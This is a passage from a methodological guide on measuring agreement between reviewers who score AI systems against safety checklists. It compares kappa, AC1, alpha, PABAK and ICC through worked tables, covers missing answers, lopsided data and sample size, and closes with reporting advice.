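For yes/no answers, expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the whole pool will differ. The draw is without replacement, so nobody can draw the same answer twice. In the six-item table, whichever answer comes first, 9 of the remaining 17 are different, giving 9/17 or 0.529. Observed disagreement is 4/18, or 0.222, and alpha is 0.58. It is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because of the draw without replacement, and this difference shrinks as the number of answers grows. For the table of 100 answer pairs, alpha is 0.701 and Scott's pi is 0.699. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for language researchers, equates alpha for two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, but because alpha pools the reviewers' answers, its closest relative is Scott's pi.)

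When an answer is missing, alpha uses the answers that remain and gives each item a weight equal to its number of answers. An item with only one answer drops out, since there is nothing to compare it with. The next table shows what happens to alpha if one of Reviewer 3's answers disappears:

| Answers used | Alpha |
|---|---|
| **All 18 answers** | 0.58 |
| **Reviewer 3's yes to item 2 missing** | 0.56 |
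| **The same gap filled in as a no** | 0.36 |
| **Reviewer 3's no to item 3 missing** | 0.78 |

Leaving the gap in item 2 blank barely changes the result. Filling it in as a no creates a false disagreement and cuts alpha by more than a third. A spreadsheet that stores blanks as zeros will make this mistake automatically. Menzner and Leidner warn against it.

In the last row, Reviewer 3's answer to item 3 is missing. It was the only no to that item, so the reviewers look much more consistent without it. Alpha can't correct for this problem. If reviewers tend to skip the items they find hardest, the gaps will remove many of the disagreements, and alpha will be too high even though the arithmetic is correct. A study should therefore report which items have gaps as well as how many gaps there are.

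The reason an answer is missing also matters. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2025), which extends Fleiss' kappa, distinguishes answers that a project planned to collect but lost from answers that it never asked for. Its formula counts only the reviewers who had the opportunity to answer. Answers that the project never asked for are less worrying, provided that the organisers assigned the items without regard to their difficulty.

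### "Not applicable" and "cannot tell"

A reviewer who writes "not applicable" is judging that the question doesn't fit the system, as Hugging Face's defenders argued about usage figures for a model that anyone could download. "Cannot tell" is a judgement about the evidence, and a blank records neither judgement. Many checklists nevertheless convert all three to yes or no, usually no.

Recording inapplicable items as noes can inflate agreement. Suppose that 15 of the 45 joint noes in the table of 100 answer pairs came from items that both reviewers thought inapplicable. Without those 15 pairs, observed agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.82, negative agreement from 0.86 to 0.80 and Cohen's kappa from 0.70 to 0.64. The reviewers agreed that those items didn't apply, which is different from agreeing that the company had failed them.

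Forcing a yes or no answer can also hide disagreement. If one reviewer thinks an item doesn't apply and the other thinks the company failed it, the form records two noes, which count as agreement. Treating "not applicable" as missing also hides this disagreement, because alpha then drops the item, or at least that reviewer's answer.

How misleading it is to count "cannot tell" as "no" depends on what the checklist measures. If an item is about whether a company discloses something, and the reviewer still cannot tell after a thorough search, "no" is probably the right answer. If the item is about whether the company carried out a test, "no" treats a lack of evidence as a finding that the test never happened.

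One solution is to offer "not applicable" as a third answer and calculate agreement over all three. This raises two of the coefficients even if nobody chooses the new answer. PABAK's expected agreement is one divided by the number of possible answers, so it drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the same 100 answer pairs give 0.775 instead of 0.70. AC1 rises from 0.70 to 0.80 for a similar reason, while Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi do not change. Gwet's chapter discusses the complaint that researchers could inflate PABAK by adding dummy categories, and dismisses it as a matter of malpractice. But a checklist may have a good reason to offer "not applicable", and the figure will rise anyway. Anyone comparing two studies by PABAK or AC1 therefore needs to know how many answers each form allowed.

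Reporting two tables is clearer. The first shows whether the reviewers agreed that each item applied, and the second shows their yes/no answers where both thought the item applied. Positive agreement can be calculated for the first table by treating "not applicable" as yes.

Some projects deal with applicability before scoring starts. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* (2026) plans a study of an AI tool that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures. Two observers will check each case and remove any that don't belong in the study, then score the possible harm to patients whom the tool wrongly classed as negative. The scale has three points and no neutral option, so an observer who can't tell will still have to choose one of the three.

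### Graded scales

For graded answers, such as STREAM's three levels, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses in both the observed and the expected agreement. With linear weights, the credit falls in proportion to the distance between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it falls with the square of the distance, so small differences reduce it only slightly. If one reviewer marks an item as satisfied and another as partially satisfied, the credit is 1/2 with linear weights and 3/4 with quadratic weights. On a four-level scale, like the one for security controls, the credit for a one-level difference is 2/3 with linear weights and 8/9 with quadratic weights.

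A study that reports a weighted kappa without naming the weights omits important information. AC2 applies the same kind of weights to AC1. *PrivDev* (2026), which matches the kinds of data that software handles to a standard privacy vocabulary, uses AC2 with quadratic weights. Weighting makes no difference for yes/no answers, because with only two options all disagreements are equally large.

### Detecting a difference in severity

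If one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other, cells b and c will be unequal. Reviewer 1's yes answers total a + b and Reviewer 2's total a + c, so the difference between their totals is b − c. This difference is only 3 in the table of 100 answer pairs, compared with 10 in the earlier invented table, where the disagreements split 12 to 2.

This pattern has almost no effect on agreement coefficients. If the 14 disagreements in that earlier table had split seven and seven, Scott's pi, PABAK and AC1 would have been exactly the same, and Cohen's kappa would have been 0.717 instead of 0.720. Kappa is slightly higher for the uneven split because reviewers with different yes rates are expected to agree less often by chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) makes a similar point about alpha and other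 kappa-type measures, which can't separate a steady bias from random error.

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If neither reviewer is stricter, each disagreement is equally likely to fall in b or c, like a coin toss. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance. It is 0.6 for the 9–6 split and 7.1 for the 12–2 split. With so few disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer. A split at least as uneven as 9–6 would happen by chance 61% of the time, so it is no evidence of a difference in severity. A split at least as uneven as 12–2 would happen only 1.3% of the time.

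McNemar's test does not measure how well the reviewers agree. If all four cells held 25 pairs, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but so would kappa. A study needs both figures, preferably with confidence intervals. A high p-value also does not show that two reviewers are equally strict, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

The test also assumes that each disagreement is independent of the others, which is often wrong for checklists. If two reviewers interpret one item differently, as the security assessors seem to have done with checksums, that difference alone could add five disagreements to cell b when they review five systems. McNemar's test might then make Reviewer 2 look stricter in general, when the two differ on only one item. Listing the disagreements by item would reveal this.

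Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more reviewers, but a table of agreement for each pair is often more informative. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Four call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, and the fifth, Obstetrician E, calls 60% abnormal. Every pair that includes E agrees on at most 60% of recordings, while every other pair agrees on at least 85%. Without E, average agreement rises from 73% to 88% and Fleiss' kappa from 0.44 to 0.74. But E may be right and noticing problems that the others miss. Dropping E would improve the agreement figure either way, so a team should find out who is right before dropping anyone.

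## Which figure should be reported when almost every answer is the same?

In the last section's table of 100 answer pairs, yes and no were about equally common, and all four chance-corrected figures came to about 0.70. Answers to safety checklists are often much more lopsided, because some items cover things that nearly every developer does and others cover things that hardly any developer does. The table below also has 85 matches and 15 disagreements, but nearly all the matches are yeses.

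| | Reviewer 2: yes | Reviewer 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: yes** | a = 83 | b = 9 | 92 |
| **Reviewer 1: no** | c = 6 | d = 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The agreement figures now differ widely:

| Figure | Balanced table | Lopsided table |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| **AC1** | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| **PABAK** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
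| **Positive agreement** | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| **Negative agreement** | 0.86 | 0.21 |

### Why the figures move apart

Kappa falls because the agreement expected by chance rises. Two people who independently said yes to 92% and 89% of items would both say yes to about 81.9 items in 100 and both say no to about 0.9, giving 82.8 expected matches. The reviewers had 85, which is 2.2 more than expected out of a possible 17.2, so kappa is 2.2 / 17.2, or 0.13. In the balanced table, only 50.1 matches were expected, so the same 85 matches were 34.9 more than expected out of a possible 49.9.

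AC1 rises because its expected agreement falls. Its formula for the rate of guessing is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of all answers that are yes. This gives 0.34 when p is 90.5%, compared with nearly 1 in the balanced table. Half of those guesses match by chance, so expected agreement is 0.17 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.82. For yes/no answers, AC1's expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can come close to 1. PABAK stays the same because it depends only on observed agreement.

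Negative agreement is low because only four of the reviewers' 19 no answers matched, two from each reviewer on the same two items. If a no is a finding against the company, negative agreement is the most important figure in the table. Reviewer 1 would report eight failings and Reviewer 2 eleven, but only two would appear on both lists. Whether the other 15 were reported would depend on who did the review. This problem is hard to see from observed agreement, since 83 of the 85 matches are on items where neither reviewer found anything wrong.

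Correcting negative agreement for chance gives the same value as kappa. If the two reviewers' answers had been unrelated, negative agreement would have been about 0.09, so the corrected value is (0.21 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or 0.13. Correcting positive agreement in the same way also gives 0.13, because unrelated answers would have produced a positive agreement of 0.90.

### The same pattern in real data

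Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first answered a yes/no question about whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, a task related to applying a checklist to AI systems, though not the same. Two scientists independently answered this question for each of 908 criticisms, some written by human reviewers and some by AI models.

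| | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| **AC1** | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| **Both said correct** | 470 | 273 |
| **Only one said correct** | 87 | 42 |
| **Both said incorrect** | 11 | 25 |
| **Agreement on "incorrect"** | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues published the first three rows, and the rest can be calculated from their other counts. Scientists answered a second question only if they thought a criticism was correct, so the number of criticisms with two answers to that question is the number that both scientists thought were correct.

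Measured by observed agreement or AC1, the scientists' agreement was almost the same for AI-written and human-written criticisms. But when one scientist thought an AI-written criticism was wrong, the other agreed more than half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for human-written criticisms. Kappa reflects this difference much more than AC1 does. Kim and colleagues used AC1 as their main figure because the answers were so skewed, and concluded that judgements of correctness were largely stable between scientists. That is true of the criticisms the scientists judged correct, but not of the human-written ones they judged incorrect.

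The choice of coefficient also affects which question looks hardest to agree on. Observed agreement on whether a criticism had enough evidence was 88.0%, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.86. Observed agreement on how significant the criticism was, which had three possible answers, was 59.9%, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. The evidence question had the lowest agreement by kappa, but the significance question had the lowest by AC1.

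Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give an example with three evaluators, who classified 57 medical trials. One question was whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. All three evaluators gave the same answer for 48 trials (84.2%), but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. (AC1 is higher than 84.2% because that figure counts only unanimous answers, while the coefficients use pairs of evaluators, who matched 89.5% of the time.)

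The low kappa appears to reflect real disagreement, although Zec and colleagues consider it misleading and suggest always using AC1. The three evaluators answered "community" four, zero and six times, and these ten answers covered nine trials, so two evaluators agreed on "community" only once. On another question, about the trial's design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. A reader who saw only the AC1 would probably miss this problem.

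AC1 and kappa also give different results on checklists. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* reports an experiment with PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether studies of predictive models are likely to be biased. The gap between the two coefficients was widest in the part of the checklist with the most lopsided answers and the highest observed agreement.

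### When a reviewer gives only one answer

Kappa is zero whenever one reviewer gives every system the same answer and the other does not. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) assessed 89 AI models trained on satellite images and similar data. Two raters scored the same sample of 20 models, 14 of which were accessible enough for the raters to complete the whole form. The raters agreed for 13 of those 14 on whether the developers had released what others need to replicate the model's benchmark results, but kappa was 0.00.

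One rater must have given the same answer 14 times and the other 13 times. Kappa's expected agreement is then 14/14 × 13/14, or 13/14, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. It would also be zero if the raters had matched on 999 models out of 1,000 and one of them had again given the same answer every time. AC1 for the same 14 pairs of answers was 0.923.

If both reviewers give the same single answer throughout, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined. For another item, on tools for explaining a model's output, Young and colleagues report that their raters matched on all 14 models, and again give a kappa of 0.00. These figures can't both be right, because kappa for 14 matches out of 14 is either 1 or undefined. Their AC1 for the item is 0.923, which fits 13 matches, so "14 of 14" is probably an error. They also report a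 kappa of 1.000 for whether a model comes with a way to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. None of the accessible models in the final results had this feature. If both raters answered no all 14 times, as seems likely, that kappa is undefined too.

How researchers handle undefined kappa values can noticeably change an average. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, interviewed patients and decided whether each patient had particular personality disorders. In ten of the study's 48 two-by-two tables, both raters said no for every patient, which makes kappa undefined, but the published value is 1.000. In four others, one rater said yes for a single patient and the other never did, and the published kappa is 0. With ten patients, one changed answer could therefore take the published kappa from 1 to 0, while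 AC1 would fall only from 1 to 0.89.

The average kappa over all 48 tables is 0.82. It would fall to 0.77 if the ten undefined values were left out, and to 0.61 if they were counted as zero. A study should therefore list such values as undefined and give the counts. Fourteen joint noes out of 14 show that the reviewers agreed about those 14 systems, but not whether they would recognise a yes.

### Combining items with different answers

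A researcher might try to avoid these problems by putting the answers to all items into one table. If reviewers nearly always answer yes to some items and no to others, the combined table looks balanced and kappa rises, even though the reviewers agree no more often on any item.

Suppose that two reviewers don't read any documents but know what developers usually do. On one item they each say yes at random 90% of the time, and on another they each say yes at random 10% of the time. With 100 answer pairs for each item, the expected results are:

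| | Both yes | Only Reviewer 1 yes | Only Reviewer 2 yes | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Item 2** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| **Combined** | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 |

The reviewers can't tell one system from another on either item, yet the combined kappa is 0.64, only because they know that the two items usually have different answers. This effect may partly explain Young and colleagues' overall kappa of 0.92, calculated from 182 pairs of ratings on 13 features, since some features were present in nearly all the accessible models and others in almost none.

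*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* describes a better way to combine results. The researcher calculates observed and expected agreement for each category, averages each over all categories, and puts the two averages into kappa's formula to get a pooled kappa. The same method works for checklist items. In the example above, both averages are 0.82, so the pooled kappa is correctly 0. An item on which every answer is the same no longer makes the result undefined, as long as other items have mixed answers. In a 2008 simulation by De Vries and colleagues, pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true value than a simple average of separate kappas.

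### The dispute over kappa and AC1

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Statisticians now often call this the kappa paradox, and they still disagree about whether kappa is flawed or people expect the wrong things of it.

Gwet, who devised AC1, argues that kappa is at fault because it calculates chance agreement as if every answer could be a guess. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he distinguishes easy "textbook" cases, which reviewers classify for good reasons, from hard ones, only some of which they guess. For example, if 90 of 100 developers publish a safety policy and two reviewers both find all 90, their agreement on those 90 isn't luck. AC1 is meant to remove only the lucky matches and then measure agreement on the remaining cases.

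Helena Kraemer and colleagues replied in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the population is very homogeneous. On this view, a low kappa is correct because the reviewers have few real differences to detect. The five similar systems in the first section had 95% agreement but no reliability for the same reason.

A formula in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, helps to show what each side has right. It gives kappa for two reviewers who are equally likely to be correct whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose that each is right 92% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 85% of answers however common yes is, but the other figures change:

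| True share of yes | Kappa | AC1 | Negative agreement | No answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 92% |
| **90%** | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 56% |
| **95%** | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 38% |
| **99%** | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 10% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in every row, so Gwet's supporters are right that a low kappa doesn't show carelessness. But when 99% of the true answers are yes, nine in ten of the reviewers' noes are mistakes, and anyone who acts on a no needs to know this. Kappa and negative agreement fall as the noes become less trustworthy, while AC1 rises. Kraemer and colleagues are therefore right that the low kappa reflects a real problem with the results.

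A more serious weakness of AC1 is that it can be high even when the reviewers' answers are unrelated. For Item 1 in the example above, where both reviewers said yes at random 90% of the time, kappa is 0 but AC1 is 0.78. The AC1 of 0.82 in the lopsided table is only slightly higher. If the random reviewers had said yes half the time, their AC1 would have been 0. A reader who doesn't know how common yes was can't tell whether an AC1 of 0.78 is better than random answers would produce.

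Gwet's distinction between easy and hard cases is sensible, but AC1's formula doesn't follow it closely. If disagreements come only from guesses, and half of all guesses match, the 15 disagreements in each table imply about 30 guesses. The formula gives a similar number for the lopsided table (34) but a much higher one for the balanced table (nearly 100). The rise in AC1 from 0.70 to 0.82 therefore comes from how the formula estimates guessing, and isn't evidence that the reviewers guessed less.

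For the same reason, verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1. In the most common set, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Geijer and colleagues warn that values of the two coefficients are not comparable and that these labels are inappropriate for AC1. On that scale, the random reviewers' AC1 of 0.78 would be "substantial". Kim and colleagues nevertheless call their AC1 of 0.82 for correctness "almost perfect", although the kappa for the same answers was 0.28.

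The studies that favour AC1 support it less strongly than their conclusions suggest. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, prefer it partly because it stays close to the percentage of matching answers, and Zec and colleagues argue similarly. But by that standard the percentage itself would be the best measure, and no correction for chance would be needed.

Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, made a much larger comparison, calculating ten coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with between 1 and 68 answer pairs. They also compared the results for 17 selected tables with what a person would intuitively expect. They ranked the G index first, closely followed by AC1, and considered kappa problematic. Their strongest argument is that lopsided tables are normal in research, so a useful coefficient has to work on them.

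However, the G index is the share of matches minus the share of disagreements, which equals PABAK for yes/no answers. It is observed agreement on a different scale, and it can't distinguish the balanced table from the lopsided one. Ranking it first means deciding that a match on the common answer should count as much as a match on the rare one. That may be reasonable for some purposes, but it is the point in dispute, and calculating more tables can't settle it. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, note that experts disagree even about whether an estimate of chance should depend on the number of categories, the skew of the answers or the difficulty of the task.

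### What to report

A study should report all four cells of the table so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. If the items differ in how often the answer is yes, it should report the cells for each item. It should also give observed, positive and negative agreement with their counts, since "4 of 19" is more informative than 0.21 alone.

The study should add one chance-corrected figure, and the researchers should name it before they see the answers. Otherwise they could choose between a kappa of 0.13 and an AC1 of 0.82 for the same table. Kappa is the better choice if the purpose is to find the few systems or items that fail, because it is zero when the reviewers' answers are unrelated. With several reviewers or missing answers, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha can replace it, and both fall in lopsided tables for the same reason. Researchers who choose AC1 should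 also report the value that unrelated answers would produce at the same yes rates, which is about 0.79 for the lopsided table.

Readers should not compare kappas from two checklists if yes was much more common on one of them. They should also be cautious about any kappa that depends on a handful of rare answers. If one of the 83 joint yeses in the lopsided table had been a joint no, kappa would have been 0.20 instead of 0.13. Switching to AC1 would give a steadier number, but the study would still contain very little evidence about how well the reviewers agree on a no.

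For the lopsided table, a full report needs only a few sentences:

> The reviewers gave the same answer in 85 of 100 pairs (83 both yes, 2 both no). Only Reviewer 1 said yes in 9 pairs, and only Reviewer 2 did in 6. Of the 181 yes answers, 166 matched the other reviewer's answer (0.92). Of the 19 no answers, 4 did (0.21). Cohen's kappa, which we chose before scoring began, was 0.13.

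## How many reviewers, systems and items does an agreement study need?

The kappa of 0.70 in the balanced table comes from 100 answer pairs, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. The interval narrows as a study adds systems, items or reviewers, but adding items can't make up for having too few systems, and adding items or systems can't make up for having too few reviewers.

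### The margin around kappa

If the answer pairs are unrelated to each other, the margin on either side of kappa is roughly:

1.96 × √(observed agreement × observed disagreement / number of pairs) / (1 − expected agreement)

*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a test of dental imaging software, used this formula to check that 59 patients would give a margin below 0.2. For the balanced table, the first part of the formula, 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), gives a margin of 0.07 for observed agreement. Dividing that by 1 − 0.5 gives a margin of 0.14 for kappa. The true kappa could therefore plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.84, a range that runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

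Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The lopsided column in this table assumes the same mix of answers as the earlier lopsided table, in which 83 of 100 pairs were joint yeses:

| Answer pairs | Margin, balanced answers (kappa 0.70) | Margin, lopsided answers (kappa 0.13) |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| **100** | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| **200** | 0.10 | 0.18 |
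| **400** | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| **800** | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give 784 as the number of observations needed to estimate a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05 when answers are balanced. They describe the 0.05 as the interval's total width, but 784 observations give 0.05 on each side, and a total width of 0.05 would take more than 3,000. A researcher who only needs to show that kappa is above 0.60 would need 503 observations by Monti and colleagues' method for an 80% chance of success if the true value is 0.70.

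Lopsided answers need far more pairs, about 2,700 for a margin of 0.05, because most of the information about kappa comes from the rare answer, which has few examples. The simple formula works poorly here because it treats expected agreement as a known constant. For 100 pairs it gives a margin of 0.41, whereas the fuller formula used for the table gives 0.26. The negative agreement of 0.21 in that table, based on 4 matching noes out of 19, has a margin of about 0.25, so the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly one half.

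In a very small study, a single rating can change the measured agreement substantially. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated how close 20 mechanisms for governing the use of AI models are to deployment, on a scale from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). A second person independently rated seven of them, chosen at random. The two raters gave the same rating to five mechanisms and differed by one level on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 with quadratic weights and 0.53 without weights. Ansari warns that one changed rating moves the weighted figure by roughly 0.13. If the raters had also agreed on one of the two disputed mechanisms, it would have been 0.87.

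The result is even more fragile than that. Only one set of ratings fits Ansari's figures. Both raters gave three mechanisms a 1, one a 2 and one a 3, and they disagreed on the other two, which Ansari rated 1 and the second rater rated 2. If the second rater had given a 2 to the mechanism that both rated 3, weighted kappa would have been 0.46. If the random draw had left that mechanism out, kappa for the other six would have been 0.33. Ansari reasonably prefers the raw count as a summary, but five matches out of seven is also weak evidence, with a 95% interval from 29% to 96%.

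Software can report confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa that are much too narrow. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, found that researchers often calculate these intervals with a 1979 formula, built into packages such as SPSS, that is valid only if reviewers have no agreement beyond chance. Gwet created 3,500 subjects rated by seven raters and repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 50 subjects. The old formula's 95% intervals included the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for a corrected formula. Researchers who use Fleiss' kappa should check which formula their software applies.

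### Why ten items on ten systems are worth less than 100 pairs

All these margins assume that the answer pairs are unrelated, but checklist answers rarely are. If a developer's report is vague, reviewers may disagree on many items. If one reviewer misses an appendix, the reviewers may disagree on every item that depends on it. A second disagreement about the same system then adds less information than the first.

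Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of pairs:

number of pairs / (1 + (items per system − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how strongly disagreements about the same system go together. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.2, an invented value, and balanced answers with a kappa of 0.70:

| How the study gets 100 pairs | Effective number of pairs | Approximate margin |
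|---|---|---|
| **100 systems, 1 item each** | 100 | 0.14 |
| **50 systems, 2 items each** | 83 | 0.15 |
| **20 systems, 5 items each** | 56 | 0.19 |
| **10 systems, 10 items each** | 36 | 0.23 |
| **5 systems, 20 items each** | 21 | 0.31 |

Adding more items per system soon helps very little. With ten systems and a correlation of 0.2 within each system, even a thousand items per system would provide no more information than 50 unrelated pairs. A team that has time for more scoring should therefore usually add systems before items.

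Researchers seldom know the correlation in advance, but once they have the answers they can calculate an interval without it by resampling whole systems, a method called the clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw ten systems at random from the ten in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some systems will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answer pairs for each system drawn, and count them twice if the system was drawn twice.
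3. Calculate kappa from these pairs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* recommends the same procedure for medical images, which is to draw whole patients and keep every finding from each. Clustering affects the uncertainty around kappa but not kappa itself.

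Resampling whole systems can give a much wider interval than treating the pairs as unrelated. Suppose reviewers disagree on 15 of 100 pairs, and all 15 disagreements concern two of the ten systems, eight on one and seven on the other. Treating the pairs as unrelated gives an interval for observed agreement of 78% to 92%. Resampling whole systems gives 63% to 100%, because some resamples contain neither of those two systems and others contain five copies of them in total. The wider interval is more realistic, since nobody can tell from ten systems whether such cases make up 5% or 40% of all systems. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap works less well with so few systems.

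Another way to deal with clustering is to reduce each system to one overall score and compare the reviewers' scores. Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, advises against this because it hides disagreements at the lower level (here, the checklist items) and can bias the estimate of agreement. If one reviewer fails a system only on items 3 and 8 and the other fails it only on items 5 and 12, their totals match although they disagree on four items.

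The right unit to resample depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Çögenli (2026), in *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, tested five AI assistants on questions about workplace stress and similar risks. Two raters scored 240 answers from 60 conversations on a three-point scale and gave the same score to 153 (64%). Çögenli resampled whole conversations, which shows how much the result might change with further conversations with the same five assistants. But disagreements about a conversation's overall category were concentrated in two assistants, Gemini and Le Chat. For estimating how well the raters would agree about a sixth assistant, the study's sample size is five.

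A study can sometimes include every item in the population. Only about a dozen companies publish detailed policies on catastrophic risk, and a team could double-score every policy. Gwet's corrected formula multiplies the variance by 1 − f, where f is the share of the population in the study, so the sampling margin falls to zero when f is 1. The agreement figure is then exact for those reviewers and those policies. The team still needs a margin if it wants to use the figure to predict agreement on next year's policies, which will be different documents.

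### More pairs do not correct a pooled figure

Putting the answers to all items into one table can inflate kappa, so it doesn't make up for having few systems, even though 20 systems and 20 items make 400 pairs. In the earlier example of two reviewers who answer at random, it gave a kappa of 0.64, and more lopsided items inflate kappa further. If both reviewers say yes at random 95% of the time on one item and 5% of the time on another, they match on 90.5% of answers to each. Kappa is still 0 for each item, but the pooled figure is (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.81.

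A larger study makes the pooled kappa more misleading. Its margin is about 0.08 with 100 pairs per item and less than 0.03 with 1,000, so the interval narrows around 0.81 even though the reviewers can't tell one system from another. Resampling whole systems doesn't help, because every resample contains both items.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, show that pooling ratings across dimensions can raise kappa. Five experts rated 30 answers from a drug discovery assistant on four dimensions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope. The four values average about 0.3, but the pooled kappa was 0.54. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the higher pooled figure to differences between the dimensions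 and recommend interpreting each dimension separately.

The separate results also showed that the problem was in the ratings of scope, where one expert marked 1 answer as below target and another marked 13 of the same 30. The pooled 0.54 alone would give a reader no reason to check the instructions on scope.

Results for individual items have wide margins of error, however. With 20 systems, a kappa of 0.70 for one balanced item has a margin of about 0.31, and many items will have too few noes for a useful kappa. The counts for each item are still worth publishing, because an item with seven disagreements should be examined before one with none. Averaging observed and expected agreement over items before calculating an overall kappa, as described earlier, avoids the false agreement.

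### How many reviewers?

Two reviewers are also a small sample. A confidence interval computed by resampling systems shows how closely the same two people would agree on other systems, but not how closely a different pair would agree. To study differences between reviewers, researchers usually work with total scores and split the variation in those scores into components.

In the model that Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, describe, each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the thing scored, an effect of the reviewer and an error. If S is the variance between systems, R the variance between reviewers (their differences in severity) and E the variance of the error, there are two versions of the ICC:

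- ICC for agreement = S / (S + R + E)
- ICC for consistency = S / (S + E)

Reviewer 1 scored each of the five varied systems in the first section exactly two points higher than Reviewer 2 did, so S is 22.5, R is 2 and E is 0. The ICC for consistency is 1 because the two-point gap is constant, so the reviewers rank the systems identically. The ICC for agreement is 22.5/24.5, or 0.92. Consistency is enough for a league table if the same reviewers score every company, but a pass mark requires agreement because a constant two-point difference can decide which companies pass.

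Adding systems can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. Mondal and colleagues simulated studies with 2 to 8 raters and 20 to 100 participants. With a true ICC of 0.7, no method gave an interval with a total width below 0.2 if the raters' severity varied at least as much as the error. With a hundred systems, a study can measure very precisely how strict two reviewers are, but the next reviewer may still be stricter than both.

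Using the average of several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable, because their random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab uses to show how reliability grows with the length of a test, also gives the gain from adding reviewers:

reliability of the average of K reviewers = K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

The psychiatrist study by Jafari and colleagues also gives a single-rater ICC of 0.269, which leads to these results:

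| Reviewers | Reliability of their average score |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.269 |
| **2** | 0.424 |
| **3** | 0.525 |
| **5** | 0.648 |
| **10** | 0.786 |
| **11** | 0.802 |
| **20** | 0.880 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common target, therefore takes about 11 reviewers, and each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. The figure for three reviewers, 0.525, applies only if the final score is the average of three reviewers' scores. If an organisation tests its checklist with three reviewers but then assigns one to each system, the figure to report is 0.269. Publishing 0.525 would make its assessments look about twice as reliable as they are.

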